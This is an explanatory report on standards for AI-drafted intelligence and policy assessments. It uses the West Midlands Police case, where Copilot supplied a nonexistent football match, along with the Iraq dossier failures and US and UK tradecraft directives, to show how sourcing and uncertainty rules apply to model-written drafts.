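# Standards for AI-Drafted Intelligence and Policy Assessments

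## What an assessment is and what changes when a language model drafts it

An assessment is a document that gives a decision-maker a judgment about what is happening or is likely to happen. A police force writes one before a city decides whether visiting supporters may attend a football match, and an intelligence agency writes one before a president imposes sanctions or a commander moves a unit. Civil servants write similar documents, such as the submission that asks a minister to choose between options, or the preamble in which a US agency explains why it proposes a new regulation.

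Readers of an assessment usually cannot redo the work behind it. *AI and expertise*, written for the CIA's journal by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, defines intelligence as an act of delegation, in which decision makers have a service observe the world and interpret it for them. A policymaker cannot sit in on another country's deliberations, and a military planner cannot inspect an enemy's missiles. When an analyst has a language model write part of the assessment, the analyst is delegating too, and the reader may not know it.

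### From the question to the decision

An assessment involves six steps: question, collection, drafting, review, release and decision. Suppose a food ministry has two grain ships due at the fictional Port Selin in mid-March, and its question is whether the port will be open. Embassy staff collect information from people at the harbour, while analysts gather satellite images, shipping notices and older reports. One analyst then drafts the assessment, which includes deciding what to conclude from the evidence. Colleagues and managers review the draft against its sources and the service's tradecraft, the working methods and rules that analysts learn. US agencies share a written set of these, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which grew out of the failures over September 11 and Iraq. The service releases the paper under its own name, and the ministry decides where to send the ships.

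In practice the steps form a cycle in which readers' reactions steer what analysts look for next, as *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) describes. The report comes from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US organisation that argues for faster adoption of AI in national security. Release can take many forms, from a posting on a secure website to briefings by someone who works with one senior official for a long period.

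The central paragraph of the Port Selin paper might run like this:

> A harbour official told the embassy on 3 March that the port's pilots are not allowed to take leave between 10 and 20 March. The navy will probably hold an exercise off the port in that period. The ministry should send the two grain ships to another harbour.

The opening sentence is a source report. It is accurate if the official said this, even if the official was mistaken. The sentence about the navy is a judgment, because nobody told the embassy about an exercise and the analyst inferred one from the ban on leave, and perhaps from what the navy did in earlier years. It would be a key judgment if it appeared at the head of the paper as one of the few conclusions the ministry should rely on. The advice about the ships is a recommendation, and it depends on matters the rest of the paragraph does not cover, such as the cost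 of a detour and how soon the ministry needs the grain. Intelligence services generally leave recommendations to policy officials, but a ministerial submission normally contains one.

A reviewer has to check each of these sentences in a different way. The reviewer can check the source report against the record of the conversation, test the judgment by asking what else could explain the ban on leave, and test the recommendation by asking what harm would result from being wrong. Suppose someone shortens the paragraph to "With the navy closing Port Selin from 10 to 20 March, the grain ships should divert." This is easier to read, but it presents the inference as a fact. Human editors make this mistake too, but a language model can make it on every page of a long paper within seconds, and the result will look like an improvement.

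### How a language model produces text and citations

A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) explains the models behind its drafting assistant this way in *Redbox*, the tool's official record. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions. The resulting model can reproduce the form of an assessment very well. If asked for a threat assessment, it will produce a plausible one whether or not it has any information about the threat. Much of what it writes is true, but it produces true and false sentences by the same process, so readers can't reliably tell them apart by their wording.

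Many systems therefore fetch documents before generating text. In this method, retrieval-augmented generation, a search finds the documents most relevant to the request and the system adds their text to the model's input. SCSP credits it with better answers and a lower chance of wrong inferences. How much it helps depends on whether the search covers the open web, an agency's own files or only what the user uploads. Redbox did not search the internet. It treated links as plain text and ignored images, and DSIT warned that headings, tables and footnotes could be lost when the tool converted a file. Losing footnotes is serious for an assessment because they often hold the provenance, the recorded path from a statement back to its original source. A summary can be faithful to a file's words and still lose that path. DSIT also listed the risk that officials would use the chat window as a search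 engine.

Citations need particular care because they can get into a draft in several ways that look the same to the reader. A model working without documents generates a citation as it generates any other text, so the author, title and date may be correct, combine parts of real citations, or be made up. A system that retrieves documents first will cite one that exists, though the sentence may claim more than the document supports. Some systems generate the passage first, then search for a source that resembles it and attach the best match, so the source contributed nothing to the passage. For example, the Port Selin draft could include a link to a genuine harbour notice about pilots' leave after the sentence about the naval exercise. A reader who opened the link would confirm that the notice exists but find no evidence about the exercise.

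### How far the practice has gone

On 9 April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said at an SCSP event that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, he also said that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and would build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software. These would "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards", but would not do the analysts' thinking. He expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

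The assurance about thinking is hard to reconcile with the list of tasks, because a key judgment is the conclusion of the analysis, and deciding how to word it is a large part of reaching it. Also, if the same model drafts a judgment and then compares it with the standards, the comparison is not an independent check.

It is also unclear whether people wrote or revised any of the first report. An assessment is AI-drafted if it contains text from a language model, whether or not a person revised that text. It is wholly AI-written only if nobody wrote or revised the content before release. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as wholly AI-written, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* relays a Politico account that called it fully autonomous. Ellis's statement, as Defense One reported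 it, fits either description, and Semafor provides no quotation to support the stronger one. The public evidence safely supports only "AI-drafted". The agency's plan to expand its use of AI is clearer. Semafor reported that it aimed to put AI co-workers into every analytic platform within two years. In June the agency's director, Ratcliffe, spoke of "smart risks" and of not waiting for a risk-free approach, but he also said that only people can decide which path to follow (*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026).

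The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, had been more explicit a year earlier. Its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said in June 2025 that the agency was circulating products labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) and that no human hands took part in them. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that software fills in the label automatically to show whether a machine interpreted the image or only distributed the product. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know this so they could ask further questions. The agency would not release the label's full text.

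NGA's practice is a precedent for releasing intelligence produced without human involvement and telling readers so. It is weaker evidence about written argument, since nothing in Whitworth's account shows that a language model wrote prose for these products. An analyst can check a count of aircraft on a runway against the photograph, but cannot settle from the photograph alone why the aircraft are there.

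Civil policy work offers better documented cases of drafting. By February 2025, about 2,000 British officials in the Cabinet Office, the prime minister's office and DSIT were using Redbox to summarise papers, redraft them and turn rough notes into sentences, and DSIT counted 7,000 documents processed that month. The central team retired its version in December 2025. By then the Department for Business and Trade had developed its own branch into a set of narrower tools. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes these tools, including one that checks ministerial submissions for unclear argument and thin evidence. The system cites sources by page, and its designers worked from the premise that an official who puts an AI summary into a submission has their own name on it. On legislation, Thomas-Symonds (2026) told Parliament in a ministerial answer, *Artificial Intelligence*,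 that officials most commonly use AI to check and critique drafts, and that a lead human drafter stays responsible for the text.

The US Department of Transportation reversed this arrangement. In January 2026 ProPublica reported, from department records and interviews with six employees, that the department planned to have Google's Gemini draft safety regulations and had already used AI on one unpublished aviation rule. A presenter told more than 100 staff that the model could do 80 to 90 percent of the work, which one employee took to mean that the staff's job would be to proofread. In the demonstration, Gemini produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, but one attendee recalled that it seemed to lack the regulatory text. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that they did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one: "We want good enough."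 By July, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) had reported wider concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

### Why agencies want it

The strongest argument for using a model is that it can go through far more material than any analyst could read. A typical intelligence product rests its central claim on a few strong pieces of evidence, and SCSP points out that an analyst who gathers and weighs evidence by hand may miss a piece that complicates or contradicts the claim. The CIA already has a tool for open sources, OSIRIS. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*, OSIRIS summarises large amounts of public material and lets analysts ask questions about it through a chatbot.

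Agencies also expect or report large gains in speed. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency's cybersecurity chief expects AI to do "much faster" what now takes analysts days or weeks. The Institute for Government relays the British government's claim that Consult, its tool for grouping responses to public consultations, works a thousand times faster than human analysts. NGA has given the most detailed numbers, but they are for maps. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) said that a map that once took about two months now takes 20 minutes, and that the agency made 7,500 of them in a little over seven and a half weeks, when the old process would have taken seven and a half years. By those figures, a single map was finished about four thousand times faster but the whole job only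 about fifty times faster, so the time saved on one item is a poor guide to the time saved overall.

The gain in consistency is more promised than demonstrated. Software can put the same questions to every draft at any time, and a policy adviser quoted by Dennen and Chernbumroong valued the submissions checker as "an independent pair of eyes". AI tools might also improve records. Finished papers normally leave out the alternatives an analyst considered and the doubts about each source, and The Cipher Brief's *After the intelligence cycle* argues that AI tools make it practical to record them and deliver them to the reader too.

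Most of this testimony comes from officials describing their own programmes, and it concerns time and quantity. None of it measures whether the resulting assessments were right more often. Faster drafting also does not speed up review. The Cipher Brief notes that rigorous analytic tradecraft is harder to accelerate than data handling. Zerzan thought a draft rule should take no more than 20 minutes and wanted complete drafts ready for White House review within 30 days of the first idea. His department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff, including more than 100 attorneys, according to ProPublica. If the number of drafts grows without more reviewers, each draft gets less scrutiny.

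### Three risks

An invented source is a cited document, event or quotation that does not exist. In one threat assessment, for example, West Midlands Police cited a football match that was never played. An unsupported citation names a real source that does not support the claim it is cited for.

Borrowed authority is the credibility a text gains from professional vocabulary when nobody did the work that the vocabulary implies. For example, "We assess with moderate confidence" implies that someone weighed the evidence, but a model can generate the phrase when no one has.

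Overreliance means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. It often results from automation bias, the tendency to follow the output instead of checking it, which leads people to act on its errors or miss what it leaves out.

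## A police threat assessment that cited a match never played

On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. Three weeks earlier the city's safety advisory group, which includes the council, the police, event organisers and others, had advised Villa to give Maccabi's supporters no tickets. The group relied mainly on West Midlands Police. A week after the advice, the force explained its reasons in a written report that cited a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The reference to the match came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that the force's intelligence manager had used as a search tool.

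Two inquiries let readers follow the error closely. At the Home Secretary's request, the chief inspector of constabulary examined the force's assessment, using about 200 documents, 20 interviews and recordings of the group's meetings. He gave his preliminary findings in a letter of 14 January, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, followed on 22 February and drew partly on confidential evidence.

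### The briefings and the ban

The force first assumed that away fans would attend. It changed its position after reading official Dutch reports and holding a video call on 1 October with the commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Nobody recorded the call. The British officer on it took notes by hand, wrote them up as an email eight days later and did not keep the originals, so Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said.

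The silver commander briefed the safety group orally on 7 October. Cooke found nothing materially wrong with the briefing, apart from a colleague's remark about the number of flags burned in Amsterdam. On 9 October the group's chair told the force that the proposal to exclude away fans had been challenged, and asked for a "slightly more clear rationale". The gold commander replied the next day with a letter that contained false statements and gave a one-sided account of the disorder. For example, it described Maccabi fans setting fire to Palestinian flags, but the inspectors knew of only one report that one person had tried to burn one flag.

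On 16 October other officers briefed the group again, and it advised Villa to cut Maccabi's allocation to zero. These officers did not repeat the letter's errors, but Cooke pointed out that the errors would have been in the gold and silver commanders' minds when they decided what to recommend.

The force had good grounds for concern. It held intelligence that people in some local communities were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match, and it expected widespread protests. But the Home Affairs Committee identified the force's view of events in Amsterdam as the "tipping point" that moved it from managing the away fans to excluding them, so the accuracy of that view mattered a great deal.

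### The eight errors in the written report

The advice drew heavy public criticism, including from the Prime Minister. The chair then asked the force for a written report of its information and intelligence, which had to be "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The group would use the report to reconsider the issue from scratch on 24 October. The silver commander prepared the report, which repeated inaccurate statements from the gold commander's letter. The most senior level of the force approved those statements. Cooke's letter lists eight inaccuracies.

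| Claim in the written report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers over several days | Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200; the force's own record of their briefing gave about 2,000 |
| More than 200 of the 2,800 travelling fans had links to the Israeli Defence Forces | The force ran several sources together and stated the result as fact |
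| The day before the match, 500 to 600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities on purpose | Fans targeted individual Muslims and pro-Palestinians, but not the residential areas where many Muslims live |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police spoke of one flag; official Dutch reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions one assault on one driver; attackers also damaged other taxis and scooters, which may have been empty |
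| They threw innocent members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The West Ham match is an invented source. The other seven claims were based on some real information, which the force exaggerated or confused. The Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers, but only as the number they understood the French had deployed in Paris for an Israeli national team match. The chief constable later called the figure a "professional assumption". The gold commander's letter had said 2,000, so a reviewer comparing the two documents would have seen the number more than double in two weeks. The claim about the river presented the victim's fellow supporters as the attackers, although the force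 had assessed Dutch reports that gave the correct version.

Apart from the match, every error made the disorder, or the Maccabi fans' part in it, look worse. Careless mistakes would normally go in both directions. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs, had influenced the content of the force's assessments and how strongly it presented them. He found no evidence that antisemitism played a part in the recommendation.

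The force also skipped its own procedure. Some of the material did not go through its dedicated intelligence structure, and the bronze commander for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. As a result, the force did not properly validate everything it relied on. It also failed to redact sensitive intelligence from the report, which later leaked to the media.

### The denials and the admission

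On 1 December MPs asked the chief constable, Craig Guildford, where the West Ham match had come from. He attributed it to "social media scraping" and denied that an AI search was responsible. On 6 January he told them, "We do not use AI." According to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, he said this time that an officer had searched football intelligence systems, found nothing and "basically Googled" for earlier matches. He gave the inspectors the same assurance about AI, but another interviewee from the force told them clearly that the match came from a Copilot search.

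Guildford wrote to the Home Affairs Committee on 12 January to correct his evidence and apologise. In a letter of 15 January, he wrote that he had learned of the Copilot search on 9 January (Guildford, 2026). The committee accepted that he had not misled it intentionally, because it saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff had not at first told him about it. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and he had had five weeks since the first question to find out. The committee called this "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

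### How far Copilot was responsible for the ban

For the West Ham match, the dates do not support Computing's headline, which put the AI error "behind" the decision to ban the fans. The safety group advised the ban on 16 October, and the match reached it in a report dated 23 October. The false match had been in the force's internal plans since September, but it was not evidence of how Maccabi's fans behave, so it was a weak reason for excluding them. At most, the written report helped to keep the ban in place. The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), says the report of 24 October "underpinned" the decision, which is hard to reconcile with this order of events unless the IOPC means the later reconsideration.

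The case that AI influenced the ban is stronger for the claims about Amsterdam than for the West Ham match. Cooke's letter attributes only the match to Copilot, but the Home Affairs Committee cited confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about the disorder also came from a Copilot query. The committee wrote that some of the questionable information in the gold commander's letter of 10 October, which preceded the advice, came from an AI search. If this is right, AI output was part of the case for the ban before the group decided.

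The MPs did not specify which claims came from Copilot. Their examples of questionable information in the letter include the figure of 2,000 Dutch officers, but the force's records attribute that number to the Dutch briefing. The MPs also found it hard to say exactly why the inaccurate account was accepted. Neither inquiry found that the group would have decided differently without Copilot, and the lost notes, inflated figures and late consultation of local Jewish representatives were human failings.

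### Consequences and recommendations

On the day Cooke's letter came out, the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told the House of Commons that she had no confidence in Guildford but could not sack him, West Midlands News reported. Guildford retired that month. He received £57,800 on leaving, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure*. The force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026).

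The watchdog opened an investigation in January, and on 26 August 2026 it announced that it was investigating the conduct of five people. Three are being investigated for possible gross misconduct: Guildford, who may have had oversight of the written report and failed to ensure that it was properly checked; a senior officer who led the work of compiling it; and a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and then did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Two more senior officers are being investigated for possible misconduct. The IOPC stressed that disciplinary proceedings will not necessarily follow, but the investigation shows that officials who oversee or compile a document can be called to account for an error from someone else's AI search.

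The Home Affairs Committee also blamed the safety group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards. The events in Amsterdam were on the public record, so the group could have questioned the force's account without access to intelligence. The MPs recommended that the Cabinet Office, which was already reviewing the guidance for such groups, consider how much challenge the groups should have the resources to provide. Birmingham City Council accepted that there were "clear actions" for it to take and commissioned its own independent review.

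The inspectorate published its full report on 4 September 2026, under Cooke's successor, Michelle Skeer. It called for a government review of public safety at events and made 36 further recommendations. Police Professional describes those that concern AI:

- The College of Policing, which sets professional standards for the police, should update its guidance on managing intelligence to cover AI.
- Chief constables should put robust quality checks around any intelligence product or risk assessment prepared with AI.
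- The UK Resilience Academy should publish new guidance for safety groups by the end of 2026. Under it, group members and event organisers should declare where they have used AI tools and treat AI-generated material as always needing verification by a person.

These measures address the West Ham error better than the report's other errors. A quality check that applies only to AI-assisted work would have missed any of the other seven errors that people made without AI. A duty to declare AI use depends on staff admitting to it, and here the use was unauthorised and the force's leaders did not know about it. "Verification by a person" also needs a precise definition, because several people handled the West Ham claim before it reached the safety group and none of them stopped it.

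### Where ordinary checks would have caught the match

Guildford traced the claim to 5 September, when the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The force's dedicated football officer had also searched Google. Football results are public, so looking up either club's matches for 9 November 2023 would have exposed the error in minutes. If Guildford was right in January that the football intelligence systems contained nothing about the match, that was a warning, since a recent Maccabi match in England should have left some trace there. Accepting Copilot's answer anyway looks like automation bias, though neither inquiry examined this.

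The manager emailed the result to the silver commander the same day, and the commander put it in the operational plan. A rule that every fact in the plan must cite its source would have stopped the error at this point. The commander would have had to either cite Copilot as the source for the match or find a record of it, and no record existed.

On 17 September the intelligence manager briefed the first gold meeting on the match. If the match had been real, it would have been among the best available evidence of how Maccabi's supporters behave in England. The obvious next step was to ask the police in London about it, and they would have replied that they had never policed such a match. As far as Cooke could tell, the force asked only the Dutch police about their experience with these fans.

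The written report was another chance to catch the error in October. The bronze commander for intelligence could have caught it in review, but only by looking up the match independently, because the claim had come from the intelligence manager. The senior officers who oversaw the report could have asked for the source of each factual claim. So could the members of the safety group on 24 October, who needed only a list of past results to check the match.

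After MPs asked about the match on 1 December, the force could have traced the reference from the report to the plan and then to the email of 5 September. The email would have led to the person who ran the search, who could have said which tool produced the answer. Guildford did not learn this until 9 January, three days after he told Parliament that his force did not use AI.

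## The standards written after the September 11 and Iraq failures

Most of the errors in the West Midlands report were similar to ones that analysts in Washington and London made, without any AI, before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The rules that intelligence agencies now apply to written assessments come largely from the inquiries into the Iraq intelligence failure and the attacks of September 11, 2001.

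### What the inquiries found

The 9/11 Commission reported in July 2004 that US agencies had held information about parts of the plot without putting it together. For example, the CIA knew by early 2000 that one future hijacker had a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not put them on a watchlist until August 2001. Analysts had also stopped assessing the threat as a whole, and their last national estimate on terrorism before the attacks dated from 1997.

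On Iraq, the agencies concluded more than their evidence supported. In October 2002 they issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of assessment, concluding that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. A Senate inquiry concluded in July 2004 that most of the major key judgments overstated the underlying reports or were not supported by them. Analysts had not explained their uncertainty to policymakers. They had also built new assessments on older ones without carrying the doubts forward, which the senators called layering.

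The worst source was an Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball. He had sought asylum in Germany, where he told the intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. US defence intelligence circulated almost 100 reports of what he said, although the Germans would not let American officers question him. The WMD Commission, a presidential panel that reported in March 2005, found that the US judgment on mobile laboratories rested almost entirely on him and that he had invented his account. Some CIA officers had doubted him before the war, but readers of the estimate did not learn of these doubts and could not tell how much of the case came from one person.

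Britain had similar trouble with its sources. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), known as the Butler Review, examined five main sources of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6). After the war MI6 stood fully behind only two, whose reports had been less alarming than the others'. Curveball's reports about Iraqi biological agent, which came through an allied service, were "seriously flawed". The review suggested several reasons for these problems: information had passed through long chains of people, MI6 had asked proven agents about matters they did not usually report on, and the shortage of sources had led it to trust untried ones.

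### How two British dossiers lost their caveats and sources

On 24 September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. It drew on papers by the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which assesses intelligence for ministers. According to the extracts in Fox News' *Raw Data*, Butler found that the drafters had worked hard to keep every statement within the JIC's judgments, but that the dossier did not include the JIC's warnings about the limited intelligence behind some of those judgments.

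The caveats disappeared in stages, starting in the JIC's own papers. The Committee of Privy Counsellors found that key judgments on the front page lacked qualifications that appeared later in the text, and thought a busy reader might miss the difference between "the intelligence indicates" and "the intelligence shows". Officials dropped more caveats when they turned the papers into the dossier. On 9 September the JIC had written that production of the nerve agents sarin and VX would depend heavily on hidden stocks of ingredients. Salon (2004) reported that the dossier omitted this condition, along with the JIC's admission that it had little evidence about where Iraq would make such agents. Finally, in the foreword, Tony Blair, the prime minister, called Iraq a "current and serious threat to the UK national interest". The Iraq Inquiry of 2016 concluded that this was Blair's own belief and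 did not reflect the JIC's view, according to The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq war*.

The dossier's most famous claim was that Iraq could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Decision to go to War in Iraq* (2003) objected to its prominence because the claim came from a single uncorroborated source. The claim also did not specify which weapons it meant, and the intelligence seems to have concerned battlefield munitions, not long-range missiles. PBS (2004) reported that Butler's inquiry concluded the claim should not have appeared in that form, and that Butler spoke of a suspicion that the drafters had included it because it was "eye-catching".

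Butler found no deliberate distortion, but told reporters that leaving out the warnings was "a serious failing". The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004) also reports the finding that the government had placed more weight on the intelligence than it could bear. Honest edits can together produce a misleading document if each one makes the text a little shorter and firmer.

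The government issued a second dossier in February 2003. A communications unit that reported to Alastair Campbell, Blair's communications director, compiled it partly from MI6 material and partly from a published article by Ibrahim al-Marashi, a student and writer on Iraqi affairs. The compilers did not name al-Marashi or ask his permission. They changed his description of Iraqi intelligence "monitoring" foreign embassies to "spying" on them, and aid to "opposition groups" abroad to support for "terrorist organisations". Blair, who did not know where the text came from, described it to the House of Commons as "further intelligence".

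Al-Marashi learned of the copying from an email by Glen Rangwala, a Cambridge academic, and feared for relatives still living in Iraq. The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee called the plagiarism and the unmarked changes "wholly unacceptable". It also regretted that the scandal had distracted from the dossier's information, which it thought important. Nobody at the JIC had cleared the document. Afterwards the government required JIC approval for any publication that includes intelligence.

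Of these failures, the February dossier most resembles what can happen with an AI draft. A model can combine a secret report and a web article in the same confident prose and change the meaning of both as it paraphrases. The reader then cannot tell which source each sentence came from.

### The 2004 Act and the nine tradecraft standards

In December 2004, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created a Director of National Intelligence. The Act required the Director's office (ODNI) to make someone responsible for the integrity of finished analysis. Reviewers were to check whether papers properly described their sources, expressed uncertainty, separated intelligence from analysts' assumptions and, where appropriate, included alternative analysis. The WMD Commission reported three months after Congress passed the Act, although McMahon (2024), in *Analytic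 Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, writes that the Act incorporated the findings of both the 9/11 and WMD commissions.

ODNI turned these provisions into Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203. The first version dates from 21 June 2007, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX*. Under the version now in force, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysis must be objective, independent of political consideration, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine tradecraft standards. The directive does not mention Iraq or September 11, so the pairings in the table are inferences. The evidence is strongest for the first four standards, which follow the Act closely.

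| Standard | What the analyst must do | A failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources | Describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods | Readers of the US estimate did not learn how much rested on Curveball |
| 2. Uncertainty | Say how likely the event is, how confident the analysts are, and why | The September dossier lost the JIC's warnings about thin evidence |
| 3. Information and judgment | Keep reported information apart from assumptions and conclusions | Analysts took it for granted that Iraq still had weapons and read new reports in that light |
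| 4. Alternatives | Identify and assess other plausible explanations | The JIC did not normally include alternative or minority hypotheses |
| 5. Relevance | Address the reader's concerns and explain what the analysis implies for them | Officials had no recent national estimate on terrorism in 2001 |
| 6. Argument | Put the main message first and support each judgment with evidence and reasoning | Most major key judgments on Iraq went beyond the reports or lacked support |
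| 7. Change | Say whether major judgments differ from earlier ones, and why | Analysts layered new estimates on old ones and dropped the doubts |
| 8. Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgment the evidence allows and word it precisely | Readers could not tell which weapons the 45-minute claim meant |
| 9. Visuals | Use maps, charts and images where they make the message clearer | The US showed the United Nations drawings of mobile laboratories that relied on Curveball's account |

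Standard 2 of the directive includes a fixed scale of likelihood terms. Under standard 3, analysts should state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what would follow if it were wrong. The Port Selin paper, for example, assumes that the harbour stops pilots' leave only for naval exercises. If it also stops leave for dredging, the main judgment loses most of its support.

### Citations, the British standards and recent changes

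A second ODNI directive, ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers sources in more detail. It calls for a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a specific judgment depends on one. The note normally gives the source's originator, title, date and page, and enough information to find it again. Analysts must also describe a source's quality where it bears on a judgment. This source descriptor may cover the source's access, motives and possible bias, and the age of the information. For an intelligence report, analysts must take the descriptor from the report itself and flag and explain any substantial change.

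ODNI also strongly encourages a source summary statement, which should assess the sources' overall strengths and weaknesses, which sources matter most to the key judgments, and where they support or contradict each other. For the mobile laboratories, an honest statement would have said that nearly everything came from one man whom the Americans could not question. Endnotes alone might have suggested broader support, because a long list of report numbers looks like a lot of evidence.

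Several rules in ICD 206 suit AI drafts well, although ODNI wrote them long before analysts had language models:

- A citation should lead to the most original source that presents the information in usable form.
- Analysts may list further reading, but not merely to show how much research they did.
- If a source may change or disappear, such as a web page, a phone call or a chat transcript, the agency must normally keep a record of it for at least a year.
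- In an emergency an agency may release a paper without full sourcing, but it must reissue the paper with the sources within 30 days.

Agencies remove the sourcing from papers intended for the public, so people outside government cannot check a published assessment the way an official can, whether a person or an AI drafted it.

In Britain, Butler asked for warnings about serious gaps to appear next to the key judgments, for routine challenge, and for a review of whether analysis should become a career specialism. Blair told Parliament that the government fully accepted the report's conclusions (Hansard, 2004). In 2005, the government created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). According to the Joint Intelligence Organisation, the holder now leads a profession of more than 1,700 analysts and maintains its standards.

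The current British standards, which PHIA (2025) published in March, call for assessments to be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely. They overlap heavily with the American standards but put more emphasis on record-keeping. Analysts should keep a fully referenced version of each paper, with notes on the evidence for and against each judgment, and record how they evaluated competing hypotheses. They should also make each judgment testable by including a hypothesis, a likelihood term and a timeframe. For example, "The navy will probably hold an exercise off Port Selin between 10 and 20 March" is testable, whereas "Tensions around the port may rise" is not, because hardly any event could prove it wrong.

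Neither set was written for everyone who produces assessments. ICD 203 excludes purely law-enforcement information, and the International Association of Law Enforcement Intelligence Analysts has its own standards, most recently in IALEIA (2026). A police force or ministry can still use the intelligence rules, most of which don't depend on secret sources.

ICD 203 and ICD 206 do not appear to have changed in 2025 or 2026. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes both, under a notice that all policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction". Earlier amendments to ICD 203 dealt with training and with the ombuds, who hears analysts' complaints about bias, and did not change the nine standards in the original 2015 text of ODNI's *Analytic Standards*. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization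 Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) describes a bill that would add an annual survey of analytic objectivity and training on avoiding political bias. The rules on AI are mainly in other documents, including ICD 505, a directive on AI, and ICS 206-01, a citation standard that ExecutiveGov says covers AI-backed services.

### How far an AI draft can meet each standard

McMahon, a US intelligence analyst on a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center, made an early attempt to define what an AI tool must do to meet ICD 203. The paper covers only standards 3 and 4, which seemed the easiest to test, and sets criteria but reports no test. A later opinion article in The Cipher Brief calls for new standards on AI but also contains no test. What follows is therefore based mostly on reasoning from the text of the standards. A model with the right files can do much of the work that standards 3, 4, 6 and 7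 require. The other standards depend more on people who know the sources, the reader or the outcome.

For standard 1, a model can write "a source with good access" about anyone. If it has the original reports, it can also do useful things such as copying the descriptors correctly and pointing out that six reports go back to one person. But it cannot learn from the file whether the harbour official at Port Selin is honest, or how the official heard about the ban on leave. Somebody has to ask the official or the embassy officer who knows them. The American analysts who relied on Curveball had the same problem, and a model reading the same reports would have had it too.

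The main risk with standard 2, on expressing uncertainty, is that a draft will seem authoritative because it includes the elements the standard calls for. A model can list gaps in the evidence, name events that would change the judgment, and produce a probability. The analyst still has to decide whether the stated confidence fits the sources, taking into account anything relevant about them that is not in the file.

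For standard 3, McMahon wants the tool to cite its sources, quote their exact words and avoid characterising facts unless asked. The paper's example is a surveillance report on a suspected spy. The tool should state that the suspect drove through stop lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street before it suggests that the suspect was driving "evasively". It should then cite a source for what evasive driving looks like. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool must revise its conclusion. A model can actually do most of this, and a reviewer can check it line by line. Assumptions are harder, because a model asked for them will produce a sensible list, but they may not be the ones that shaped the judgment.

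Models are probably most useful on standard 4, the analysis of alternatives. A model could suggest within seconds that Port Selin stopped its pilots' leave because of dredging, a labour dispute or an unusually large number of ships. The Cipher Brief argues that AI can now test competing hypotheses on a scale that used to take too much labour. The danger is that a model will offer weak alternatives only to reject them. McMahon's criteria guard against this by requiring that each alternative be plausible and that the tool explain why the alternative is less persuasive than the main judgment. Someone may still have to collect new evidence to choose between the explanations, for example by phoning the dredging company.

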